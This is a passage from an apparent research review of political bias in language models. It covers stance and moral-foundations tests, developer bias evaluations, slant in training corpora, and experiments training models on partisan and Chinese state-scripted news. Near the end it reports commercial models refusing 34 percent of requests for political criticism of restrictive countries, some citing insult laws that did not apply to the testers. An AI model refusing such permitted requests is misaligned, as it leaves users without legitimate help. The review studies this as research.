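A stance label shows which side a text takes but little about how it argues. Lim and Röttger note this limitation and point to work by Yejin Bang and colleagues that separates what a model writes from how it writes.

In *GPF-LIVENEWS*, Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026) measure how a model's answers change with the audience, rather than what stance they take. They gave 23 models fresh stories from the BBC and Reuters, along with questions from users who identified themselves as, for example, a rural American or a Muslim. They used 42 identities and seven kinds of question, such as how the story affects the user's community. For each story, they scored how much the content and emotional tone of the answers varied across identities. Questions about policies and actions produced the most variation in content. But the content score is based on weighted word counts, so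 it rises even when answers make the same point in different words or merely repeat the user's identity. Haque and colleagues treat a high score as a reason for a person to read the answers, not as proof of bias.

### Moral foundations

Researchers commonly measure moral foundations with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they judge right and wrong, or the Moral Foundations Vignettes, in which they rate how wrong a particular act is. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, cites work by Nunes and colleagues in which models were inconsistent between the two, so a model's profile on one may not carry over to the other.

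Kirgis gave 116 vignettes to 21 models and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans from 2015. In one vignette about loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. The model rates each act from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). Where the developer reveals probabilities, the score is an average of the three likeliest ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

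> score = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃

A model that gives a probability of 0.7 to a rating of 3, 0.2 to a 4 and 0.1 to a 2 scores 3.1. If people rated the same act 2.8 on average, the model is 0.3 points stricter. For the other models, Kirgis averaged ten separate answers.

The models ranked the acts in much the same order as people did. On average, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. American liberals differ from conservatives in the same way. The gap between models and people was widest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. For nearly every developer, the larger and newer models were further from the human average.

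A gap from the average is not necessarily an error, because Americans disagree with one another about loyalty and authority. The cause of the gap is also unclear. Models from the same developer resembled each other, which is consistent with an effect of post-training, but Kirgis did not test this. Kirgis also suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. If so, a low loyalty score may have little to do with politics. The foundations also grouped somewhat differently than they do in people. Models that were strict about loyalty were usually strict about authority and sanctity too, as the theory predicts, but strictness about care correlated more with strictness about authority and sanctity than with strictness about fairness.

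### Developers' tests of even-handedness

American developers have a commercial reason to test for political bias. Fortune (2025) reported that they faced new government procurement rules and that complaints about bias could become a business risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests that autumn, but the companies count different things as bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) treats bias as unequal help to opposing political sides. Each of its 1,350 pairs of prompts makes the same kind of request from both sides, such as a case for the Democrats' health policy and a case for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66). Small differences in this ranking mean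 little, because the Claude models had standing instructions to be even-handed, and Gemini and GPT-5 had no standing instructions. The test also recorded how often models refused and how often they acknowledged the opposing view. Opus 4.1 acknowledged it most often, in 46 percent of its answers.

GPT-5, as a second grader, agreed with Claude's verdict on 92 percent of the pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. High agreement between models does not make their verdicts right, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6, so the test has little room to show improvement.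 Anthropic still checks for political bias before a release, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on it.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer's bias from 0 to 1, based on whether it dismissed the user's view, amplified it, presented a political opinion as the model's own, covered one side more than another or refused without good reason. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and an older reasoning model, o3, scored 0.138, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Bias was greatest when the question was emotionally charged. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above 0. The company estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political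 bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so readers can infer little from this figure about the ones that do.

A model could do well on Anthropic's test and still have a strong default frame. It might write equally good essays for and against the border rule, yet begin by mentioning the full shelters whenever a user asks what the rule does. OpenAI's criterion of one-sided coverage could identify this, but only if the grader detects it, and the models in Liu's test were poor at diagnosing framing. A grader trained on much the same news may also mistake the most common frame for the neutral one.

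Andrew Hall and two co-authors had users judge the political slant of models. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people overwhelmingly saw a left-wing slant in some of the most popular models. Asking users avoids relying on a model as the judge, but it measures how far a model is from what users consider neutral, which depends on the news they read.

### The same policy for different reasons

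One model might give arguments against the death penalty on the grounds that courts sometimes convict innocent people, and another on the grounds that a state should never kill. IssueBench would label both "only con". The difference would appear only if the question changed, for example by adding that new evidence had removed all doubt about guilt, which would undercut the first argument but not the second. A third model might object to the cost of appeals, which is hardly a moral stance.

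Röttger and colleagues ran into this problem when all the models they tested strongly supported legalising same-sex marriage, as Democratic voters do. The scores are consistent with a partisan lean, but also with developers having trained the models to "encourage fairness and kindness", a phrase from OpenAI's guidelines.

Moral foundations instruments record which wrongs a model takes seriously, but they don't show which policies it favours, because the same foundation can support opposing policies. Kirgis came closer to recording reasons by inviting the models to explain their ratings and measuring how close their words were to the vocabulary of each foundation. Models from xAI, the developer of Grok, used less language of care and fairness than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Kirgis asked for the rating before the explanation, so the explanation may not describe what led to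 the rating. Moral vocabulary is also only a rough guide to moral argument, as Becker and colleagues found with German texts.

An experiment could therefore miss an effect of framing. Suppose a model supports the border rule because the shelters are full. After further training on articles about families, it might still support the rule, but now because a closed centre is safer for children than a crowded shelter. Its stance score would be the same before and after. To detect the change, a researcher would have to record the side the model takes and also label the considerations in its answers, as Card and colleagues did for news articles.

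## Political slant in training corpora and in the models trained on them

If the framing of news shapes a model's stance, the slant of the training text should appear in the model's answers. Researchers can compare the two only for models whose developers have published the training data, and most of these models are small and have few users.

### News in the open corpora

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. Developers then filter the pages by language and quality and remove duplicates. News articles are mixed in with recipes, shop pages and forum threads, and usually aren't labeled as news.

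Ceron and colleagues roughly estimated how much news training corpora contain by matching web addresses against a list of 94 popular American outlets. These outlets supplied about 1.6 percent of the documents in RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon 2 model, and 1.3 percent of those in Dolma 3, the main corpus for OLMo 3. Their share was only 0.1 percent in Dolmino 3, the better-filtered text for OLMo 3's second round of training. Ceron and colleagues describe this count once as covering all documents and once as covering only those with a political lean. If the second description is right, the corpora contain more news than these figures suggest.

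The list also leaves out foreign outlets, small local papers and the many sites that reprint agency reports. Outlets often reprint agency text without crediting it, as Djourelova found with the Associated Press, so neither the web address nor the byline would reveal the source. Duplicate filters catch exact copies more reliably than copies with a new headline and a missing last paragraph. One agency's choice of words can therefore enter a corpus many times under different outlets' names.

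Many news publishers ask AI companies not to crawl their sites, and some sell access instead, as the Associated Press did in 2023 when it licensed part of its archive to OpenAI. If the outlets that opt out mostly lean one way politically, their absence tilts the corpus the other way without any decision by the developer. Licensed archives do not appear in open corpora, so a commercial model may have learned from far more professional journalism than OLMo 3 did.

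Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 percent of the documents they matched to their list of 94 outlets. They present this as independent support for their main finding, that the corpora lean left, but it is better evidence about the list than about the corpora. Seventy-four of these outlets, or 79 percent, are labeled left-leaning, so the left would have dominated even if every outlet had contributed the same number of articles. An outlet also gets that label whenever more of its rated articles lean left than right, even if nearly all of them are neutral.

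### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

For the main analysis, Ceron and colleagues drew random samples of up to 500,000 documents from each dataset, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. When only one model labelled a document neutral, the study used the other model's label. When one model chose left and the other right, it used Gemma's label.

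| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3's second round | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example dialogues | post-training OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Preference data | post-training OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

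The labels contain errors in both directions. On 2,923 news articles that people had already rated, the two models identified 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios could be higher than those in the table.

False alarms are harder to assess. More than nine in ten documents in these datasets are neutral, so if the models wrongly labeled just 1 percent of the neutral ones as political, those mistakes would make up about a sixth of the "political" documents in Dolma 3 and more than a third of those in the example dialogues. Ceron and colleagues also tested the labels on documents from a training corpus, but they left out the neutral ones, so the test doesn't measure how often this happens.

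The post-training ratios are the most doubtful because the text is so unlike news. The keywords for common topics in these datasets include "harmful", "stereotypes", "respectful" and "request", which suggest exchanges where an assistant warns about offensive content or declines to write it. A classifier might well label some of these exchanges left-leaning.

Framing affects these labels. The prompt told the two models to consider a document's vocabulary, its positions and what it covered or left out. It listed "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, although "estate tax" is also the tax's ordinary legal name. But the label combines all of these factors into one judgment, and choice of subject clearly contributed too. Left-leaning documents gave more coverage to minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning documents to taxation,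 Christianity and gun laws.

### From documents to policy stances

To compare the corpora with the models, Ceron and colleagues needed to score both on the same policies. They had GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, decide whether each document supported or opposed eight broad kinds of policy. About 78 percent of its labels for a given stance were correct, and it found about 84 percent of the documents that took one. The score for a corpus is:

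> corpus stance = (documents for − documents against) ÷ (documents for + documents against)

The table shows the results of this formula for the RefinedWeb counts. "Liberal economic policy" means free markets and privatisation, and "restrictive financial policy" means budget cuts.

| Policy | For | Against | Score | Supporters are mostly on the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 | left |
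| Liberal society | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 | left |
| Expanded social welfare | 658 | 310 | 0.36 | left |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 | left |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | right |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | right |
| Restrictive financial policy | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | right |
| Liberal economic policy | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | right |

RefinedWeb leans left on all eight issues, but by very different amounts. It is close to balanced on restricting migration, even though its overall left-to-right ratio is more than two to one.

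The models answered the voting-advice statements from Ceron's earlier work, again in many wordings. Most of the models supported the four left-wing policies, opposed three of the right-wing ones, and took no strong position on law and order. Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset used to train it, the correlation between the model's scores and the dataset's averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

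### Testing the correlation

That figure is weaker evidence than it appears that models get their political slant from their training text, because each correlation rests on only eight points, one per policy. The correlation for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb is 0.88, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairings also involve versions of OLMo 3, so the average covers fewer than seven independent cases.

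The wording of the policies creates a bigger problem. Support is left-wing for four of them and right-wing for the other four, so any left-leaning corpus or model tends to score above zero on the first group and below zero on the second. A hypothetical model that leans left equally on everything, scoring 0.5 on each left-wing policy and −0.5 on each right-wing one, would correlate with the RefinedWeb scores in the table at 0.91, even though nothing about it depends on RefinedWeb. That is slightly higher than the correlation for Falcon 2, which was trained on that corpus.

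So most of the correlation could arise because the corpus and the model both lean left. That is only one point of agreement, and a model could lean left for many reasons. A more demanding test would score each policy so that a positive number always meant left-wing, then check whether a model leans furthest left on the same policies as its corpus. Ceron and colleagues make one observation of this kind, that law and order has the weakest stance in both the data and the models. But the stance on migration is weaker still in RefinedWeb and the Pile, and the paper lists restricting migration among the policies that models generally oppose.

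The correlation also cannot show that a model follows its own corpus in particular. Ceron and colleagues chose model families whose training data did not overlap, hoping to rule out shared documents as an explanation. But the corpora were still nearly the same politically, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, so Falcon 2 would match the Pile nearly as well as it matches RefinedWeb. Pythia, the one model that did learn from the Pile, matched it least well of all, at 0.66, mainly because many of its answers were unusable. Similar corpora could explain why models from different developers have similar politics, as Ceron and colleagues suggest, but so could similar post-training.

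The stance labels also record only which side a document takes, so the match cannot isolate the effect of framing. Ceron and colleagues call their correlations associative and do not claim that changing the data would change the model.

### Supreme Court cases and a second look at the web

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of the problem by using narrower questions. It compares models, corpora and the public on 32 US Supreme Court decisions on subjects such as abortion, gun control and the death penalty. At least 1,500 Americans had said whether they agreed with each decision. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to eight models, 30 times each, and searched five open corpora for documents containing keywords from each case, such as "lethal injection" or the names of the parties. They then used Llama 3 70B to rate,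 from 1 to 5, how far each document supported the decision.

Two versions of the original OLMo correlated with Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. These correlations are lower than Ceron's but in some ways better evidence, because they rest on 32 points and the decisions include both liberal and conservative ones. If the match came only from a general lean to the left, the OLMo models should also have matched Democrats' answers, but their correlation with those answers was not statistically significant. The models apparently shared something more specific with the text, such as which of these disputes writers treat as settled.

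But Xu and colleagues' results do not link a model to its own training corpus either. Six of the eight models, including GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed, correlated significantly with Dolma and two other web corpora. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched none of the corpora closest to its own training data, perhaps because much of that data was not in English. Keyword search is also an imprecise way to find opinions about a ruling. Xu and colleagues' example for a case about Chicago's handgun ban is an article about gun sales under Barack Obama.

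*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), by Jaebeom You and colleagues, examines C4, a web corpus that Google used for several early language models. The researchers had a language model judge documents on 15 topics while playing people with different political views, which should make the result depend less on the model's own leanings. They found that the documents leaned strongly progressive on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights but were fairly balanced on economic topics.

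That balance is hard to reconcile with Ceron's results, in which documents against free-market policies outnumber those in favour by almost three to one in RefinedWeb. C4 may differ from RefinedWeb, but the discrepancy could also arise because the two teams chose different economic questions and labelled documents differently. Until someone applies both methods to the same corpus, the lean on social issues is better established than the lean on economic ones.

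### OLMo before and after post-training

Post-training is the main rival explanation for a model's stance. If a base model had no lean and the finished assistant had a strong one, the developers' example dialogues would be a more likely source than the news. Researchers can compare the stages directly in OLMo 3 because its developers published the model and data from each one.

Ceron and colleagues found that the base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant on every policy, though its lean was generally weaker and its answers less consistent. The correlation between the model's leanings and its training data was already 0.91 for the base model and Dolmino 3, and it rose only to 0.96 after training on the example dialogues. They conclude that pretraining had already established the match between the model and its data.

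The example dialogues used in post-training lean the same way as the pretraining text, and significantly more strongly on five of the eight policies, so OLMo 3 can't show which stage would have more influence if they leaned in opposite directions. The model's stances were stronger after post-training, but this may be because the dialogues strengthened the lean, or because they taught the model to answer the question, which made an existing lean easier to measure. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) recommends that researchers check their conclusions on both base and fine-tuned models. This is sensible, but the comparison depends on the quality of the base model's answers.

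Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tested OLMo 3 at the same stages with non-political questions. For example, they asked it to choose a random butterfly 30 times in plain words and then in 30 everyday situations, such as picking one for a birthday invitation. After training on the example dialogues, the model chose the monarch every time in the plain version and in 93 percent of the situations, which Vo and colleagues call a deep preference. When asked for a random number, it answered 42 in 73 percent of the plain versions but only 13 percent of the situations, which makes that preference shallow.

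Across 4,442 such questions, the base model had deep preferences on 9.8 percent and shallow ones on 8.0 percent. By the end of post-training, deep preferences had risen only to 12.6 percent, while shallow ones had reached 38.9 percent. The deepest preferences were the most likely to match the base model's favourite answer. After the example dialogues, 62 percent of them did, compared with 21 percent of the shallowest.

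If political stances behave in the same way, those that stay the same when a question is reworded mostly come from pretraining, and a questionnaire with a single wording will make the effect of post-training look larger than it is. Political stances may behave differently, however, because developers have a reason to train an assistant to be careful about immigration but not about butterflies. Preferences are also hard to trace to their source. Vo and colleagues searched OLMo 3's example dialogues for the origin of 1,590 preferences and could connect only a small fraction to a particular example.

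### Different dialogues for the same base model

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested post-training by training copies of the same base models, each on one of two popular sets of example dialogues. At intervals, they asked each copy 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o labelled the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. One set, WildChat, consists of real conversations with chatbots, and 72 percent of its relevant examples were neutral. A language model wrote the other set, Alpaca, and 67 percent of its relevant examples were supportive.

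The copies came to reflect the stances in their dialogues, often very early in training. On immigration, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from Llama 3 3B by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The copies had the same pretraining, so the dialogues must have caused the difference, though nobody designed either set to teach political views.

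This is better causal evidence than the correlations, but it is more about how readily a model takes a side than which side it takes. WildChat mainly taught the model to stay neutral. Alpaca's supportive answers could reflect a general tendency to agree, which Bhatia and colleagues note is common in model-written dialogues. Neither result implies that the associations from pretraining changed.

Next, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on standard preference data, in which people or other models have marked one of two replies as better. They report little or no change in stance, though some shifts were larger. One method raised support for immigration by 0.18, more than Alpaca had. Still, the two replies in a pair seldom take different sides, so the data provide little signal for changing the model's stance.

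The researchers created pairs of replies to 9,453 prompts, with one reply supporting a position and the other opposing it. With direct preference optimisation, a common training method, rewarding the supportive replies raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 0.53. Rewarding the opposed replies moved the model only part of the way towards opposing it, because the method works best on answers the model is already fairly likely to give. An older method, which penalises the model for straying from its starting point, hardly changed its stance in either direction. Developers can evidently change a model's politics in post-training, but the result depends on the stance the model had before.

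Ceron and colleagues review other studies, which found that deliberate political fine-tuning could make models slightly less left-leaning. In one, a shift trained in one language carried over to others. These studies show that post-training can move a model's stance, but not that it produced the stance of ordinary assistants.

### Countries and their models

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that political slant in models comes from humans rather than training data, at least for attitudes to countries. They compared base models and assistants from seven developers in the United States, France and China. Each model read short scenarios about two countries and chose which had acted more justifiably. In one scenario, a military aircraft strays across a border and the other country shoots it down. The countries swapped roles, so a model could not score as favouring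 China just by siding with whichever country was attacked.

The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no clear preference about China, but the assistant version favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1. This change came after pretraining and is too large to dismiss. Models from six of the seven developers moved in the direction that their home country would suggest, with the American and French ones turning against China. With only seven cases, chance could explain that count, and only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China.

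The lean may not have come from nowhere. A base model doesn't write as one consistent speaker, so one that can continue a Chinese editorial and an American one equally well might score near zero on a forced-choice test. Testing the base model this way could therefore miss a strong lean in its corpus, such as one from Chinese state media. Bladon and Bent accept that their base models may have preferences the questions did not reveal, so their title is too strong.

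One of their checks suggests that the two stages interact. When they replaced the real countries with invented ones, the Qwen assistant preferred "Zhaodong" to "Bretherland". Alibaba's post-training can hardly have included opinions about a country that does not exist. The model must have associated the Chinese-sounding name with China, using knowledge of language and the world that it presumably learned mostly in pretraining, and its preference followed from that association.

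The two sources of stance also partly overlap. The example dialogues in WildChat and Alpaca contain answers by older language models, which were trained on earlier crawls of the web. A new model could therefore pick up a news frame both from the articles and from the answers of an older model that had already absorbed it.

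## Experiments that train models on slanted news

To test how news articles change a model's answers, researchers can continue pretraining several copies of one model, each on a different set of articles, and ask all the copies the same questions. The copies start with identical parameters, so a reliable difference between their answers must come from the articles. A correlation between a corpus and a model does not show how the model would answer if the corpus were different.

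Training a model on slanted news can show that the articles affected its moral stances, but not which properties of the articles were responsible. A left-wing and a right-wing newspaper frame the same policy differently, but they also pick different subjects, report different facts and repeat different phrases. Researchers have controlled for some of these differences, but no published experiment appears to have controlled for all of them.

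### Left, centre and right news

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019, on six collections of text. Three contained news, one each from outlets that the website AllSides rated as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. The other three came from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit forums. The collections were about the same size, and the researchers used a classifier to remove hate speech from them.

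They then gave each copy the Political Compass Test. RoBERTa fills gaps in text and cannot write a reply, so they followed each statement with "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probability of words such as "agree" and "endorse" with that of words such as "disagree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a short reply, and another model judged whether the reply agreed with the statement.

The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on, but most of the shifts were small. On scales from −10 to 10, news changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 0.64, compared with 1.60 for Reddit. News had the larger effect on the economic score, changing it by an average of 0.90, compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Left-leaning Reddit posts produced a much larger shift, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03.

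A change of 0.64 is hard to interpret because it is smaller than the shift in GPT-3.5 when the questions were reworded. Feng and colleagues suggest that news and Reddit had different effects because news covers the economy more, while Reddit users argue more about social issues. If so, topic selection explains part of the pattern, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of framing.

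Training RoBERTa on more partisan text, or on the same text more times, did not push it to the extremes. The researchers also split their collections at 20 January 2017, when Donald Trump took office. Most copies ended up further from the centre when trained on the later text than on the earlier text, but events and language had both changed by then.

The slant of the training news affected hate speech detection as well as answers to the questionnaire. When the researchers trained copies of RoBERTa on identical examples of hate speech, the copy with left-leaning news in its training scored 89.9 out of 100 at detecting hatred of Black people, and the copy with right-leaning news scored 88.8. For hatred of men, the right-leaning copy scored higher, 86.9 to 85.6. These gaps are small, but they remained after a later stage of training that was the same for every copy. Deciding what counts as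 hateful is closer to a moral judgement than most items on the Political Compass Test are.

### One subject and one week of news

Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, kept the subject and date fixed and varied the outlet. They trained separate copies of BERT, another model that fills in missing words, each on a week of coronavirus articles from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio. They then compared each copy's output with the answers of Americans who named that outlet as their main news source in surveys between March and June 2020.

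The researchers turned survey questions into sentences with a gap. For example, one sentence said that closing most businesses was "___" to deal with the outbreak. BERT gave "necessary" a probability of 0.188 there before any further training. The score for a trained copy was its own probability divided by BERT's:

> score = probability after training on the outlet ÷ probability before

A copy that gave "necessary" a probability of 0.282 would score 1.5. The researchers added up the probabilities of synonyms such as "required" so that the result would depend less on one word.

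The correlation between these scores and the share of people who chose each answer was 0.458, compared with 0.274 for BERT without further training and 0.237 for a simple model based on word sequences. The correlation remained when the researchers reworded the questions, used television or radio transcripts, or accounted for each audience's age, education, race and gender. It was stronger for audiences who paid more attention to coronavirus news.

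Still, much of a correlation like this can come from differences between questions rather than between outlets. BERT without further training gives the same answer for every audience, so its correlation of 0.274 can only reflect which answers were popular in general. Training on coronavirus news from any outlet might raise that correlation. A more informative test would compare how closely the Fox News and New York Times copies match Fox's audience.

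Even a perfect match would not show what role framing played. Two outlets that cover the same outbreak in the same week can report different facts. One may report deaths and the other bankruptcies. Outlets also cater to their audiences, so a copy trained on Fox could resemble Fox viewers even if Fox had persuaded none of them.

### Chinese state media in training text

The fullest evidence comes from six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced Chinese state media from an open training corpus to the answers of commercial models. They chose China partly because its government sends newspapers scripts to print, which makes its influence on the news unusually easy to follow.

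In their first study, they searched for this material in CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus built from web crawls. They compared its web pages with 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier project had identified as scripted and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Research assistants checked pairs just above the threshold and judged that at least 85.6 percent involved copying.

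About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Matching documents were 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but the matches were identified by copied passages and the Wikipedia pages by web address. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

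Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the rest shared only some passages with the state articles. Blocking the web addresses of state newspapers would therefore remove little of this text.

The second study looked for traces of state media in commercial models, whose training data is secret. The researchers collected 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether its output closely matched the other ten. The five OpenAI and Anthropic models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases this way, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The state phrases were much rarer in CulturaX and had more possible endings, so guesswork is an unlikely explanation. However, completing a phrase does not necessarily mean that a model will express the same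 view in its answers.

### Further training on scripted news

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Training a large model with and without state media would cost too much, so Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model whose original training included very little Chinese. They further pretrained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from Chinese newspapers under state control, and a third on general Chinese web pages, after removing pages that resembled state-coordinated media.

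Both sets of news came from the same pool of 46 newspapers, and each contained 41,517 articles. For each scripted article, the researchers chose an unscripted one of similar length from the same year and on the same broad topic. They saved each copy of the model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They then gave all the saved versions and the original model the same post-training on about 6,700 mostly English instructions.

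Finally, the researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China. A version no different from the original would win half the time. After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model won almost 80 percent of the comparisons. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the training text totalled no more than 3.3 million tokens.

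The 80 percent figure overstates the effect of state scripts, because unscripted news and web pages also made the answers more favourable. Unscripted news had a smaller effect than scripted news, and web pages had the smallest. Chinese text may be friendlier to China regardless of who wrote it. The gap between scripted and unscripted news is a better measure of what the scripts added.

The table summarises translated answers to two of the questions after 64,000 examples.

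| Further training | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes. The central government holds the power. | To some extent. They follow the law, and there are checks on the results. |
| Scripted news | No. China's socialist system is a form of democracy that reflects "people's democracy". | Yes. The government supervises them strictly and punishes misconduct severely. |
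| Unscripted state-controlled news | No. China is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system. | Yes, but with problems, such as the need for candidates to get government approval. |
| General Chinese web pages | Yes. The Communist Party leads the government. | Yes. China has a multi-party system, and voting is free. |

The first answer from the copy trained on scripted news looks like framing, because it applies the Communist Party's meaning of "democracy" to the institutions that the original model called autocratic. The second answer also makes factual claims about supervision and punishment that would give a reader who believed them a reason to think the elections fair. The model evidently learned both a vocabulary and a set of supposed facts from the scripts.

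The comparison between the two sets of news controls for more than earlier experiments did. Both sets come from state-controlled media and share the same country, language, period and pool of newspapers. But the researchers matched articles on topics as broad as "local politics" or "business and finance", and they acknowledge in their supplement that paired articles may differ in theme. Scripted articles probably mention Xi Jinping and party institutions more often, and many of the test questions were about leaders and institutions. This overlap may partly explain why the copy trained on scripted articles changed more.

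Repetition is another difference. The researchers removed duplicate articles, but newspapers that follow government scripts will still use the same set phrases. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence when it produces a lot of text, words its key ideas consistently and uses a language that is scarce in the corpus. Only the wording condition concerns framing.

The result may also carry over less well to finished assistants, because the model received the state news shortly before the test, and recent training tends to have more influence than earlier training. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the post-training instructions into Chinese. The margins of error cover variation between questions but not between repeated training runs. However, the main result held with Llama 3.1 8B and with a method that adjusted fewer parameters.

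The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. It spread most to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the training text, and less to English. One explanation is that the model had seen little Chinese except state newspapers, so questions in Chinese prompted it to imitate them. The smaller effect in English is better evidence that the model's default stance had changed.

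### Chinese and English questions

If commercial models learned from the same material, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5. The researchers translated one answer in each pair so that the assistants could not tell which language the question was asked in. On questions about China, the assistants rated the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

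With language models as judges, the figure for China was 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude Opus. Larger models from the same developer had a wider gap between the languages. Answers about Russia and North Korea were also often more favourable in Chinese, but answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with real questions people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It used 822 messages to ChatGPT and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese. Lim and Röttger found a similar language gap with writing requests, but they did not run a training experiment that could suggest its cause.

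The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its national language, so each country's own media probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. Waight and colleagues asked four models about each country in English and in its own language. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government and institutions. Answers about the United States or China in the same languages generally did not show this pattern, which suggests that the languages themselves did not cause it.

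These models are now old, but the researchers have repeated their tests with newer ones. They report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the findings held, including for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

The comparison between countries is only a correlation, and it measures media control as a whole rather than framing alone. Governments that restrict the press decide which events reporters cover and which facts they leave out, as well as how they describe events. Censorship can produce answers that favor the government by removing criticism from the corpus, even if none of the remaining text is slanted.

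Developers' choices can also make models treat political requests differently depending on the country. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, describes how the Oversight Board, a body that reviews Meta's decisions, tested ten commercial models. The models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism in countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14 percent in freer countries. Some cited laws against insulting a king, although the testers were in Australia. Two models refused no such requests for any country, so the refusals probably depend heavily on how developers train their models. But a rule that protects a government in every language would not explain why answers about it are friendlier in one language than in another.

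### Attempts to keep the facts fixed

Feng, Chu, Waight and their colleagues all used real articles, and two real articles rarely contain exactly the same facts. Liu's rewritten articles are better suited to a framing experiment because their facts stay fixed, but Liu did not train a model on them.

De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, built a much larger collection. They had a language model restate 191,817 factual claims in five styles, including emotional, sensationalist and backed by an unnamed authority. A second model rejected versions that changed the claim, leaving about 1.07 million claims, including the originals.

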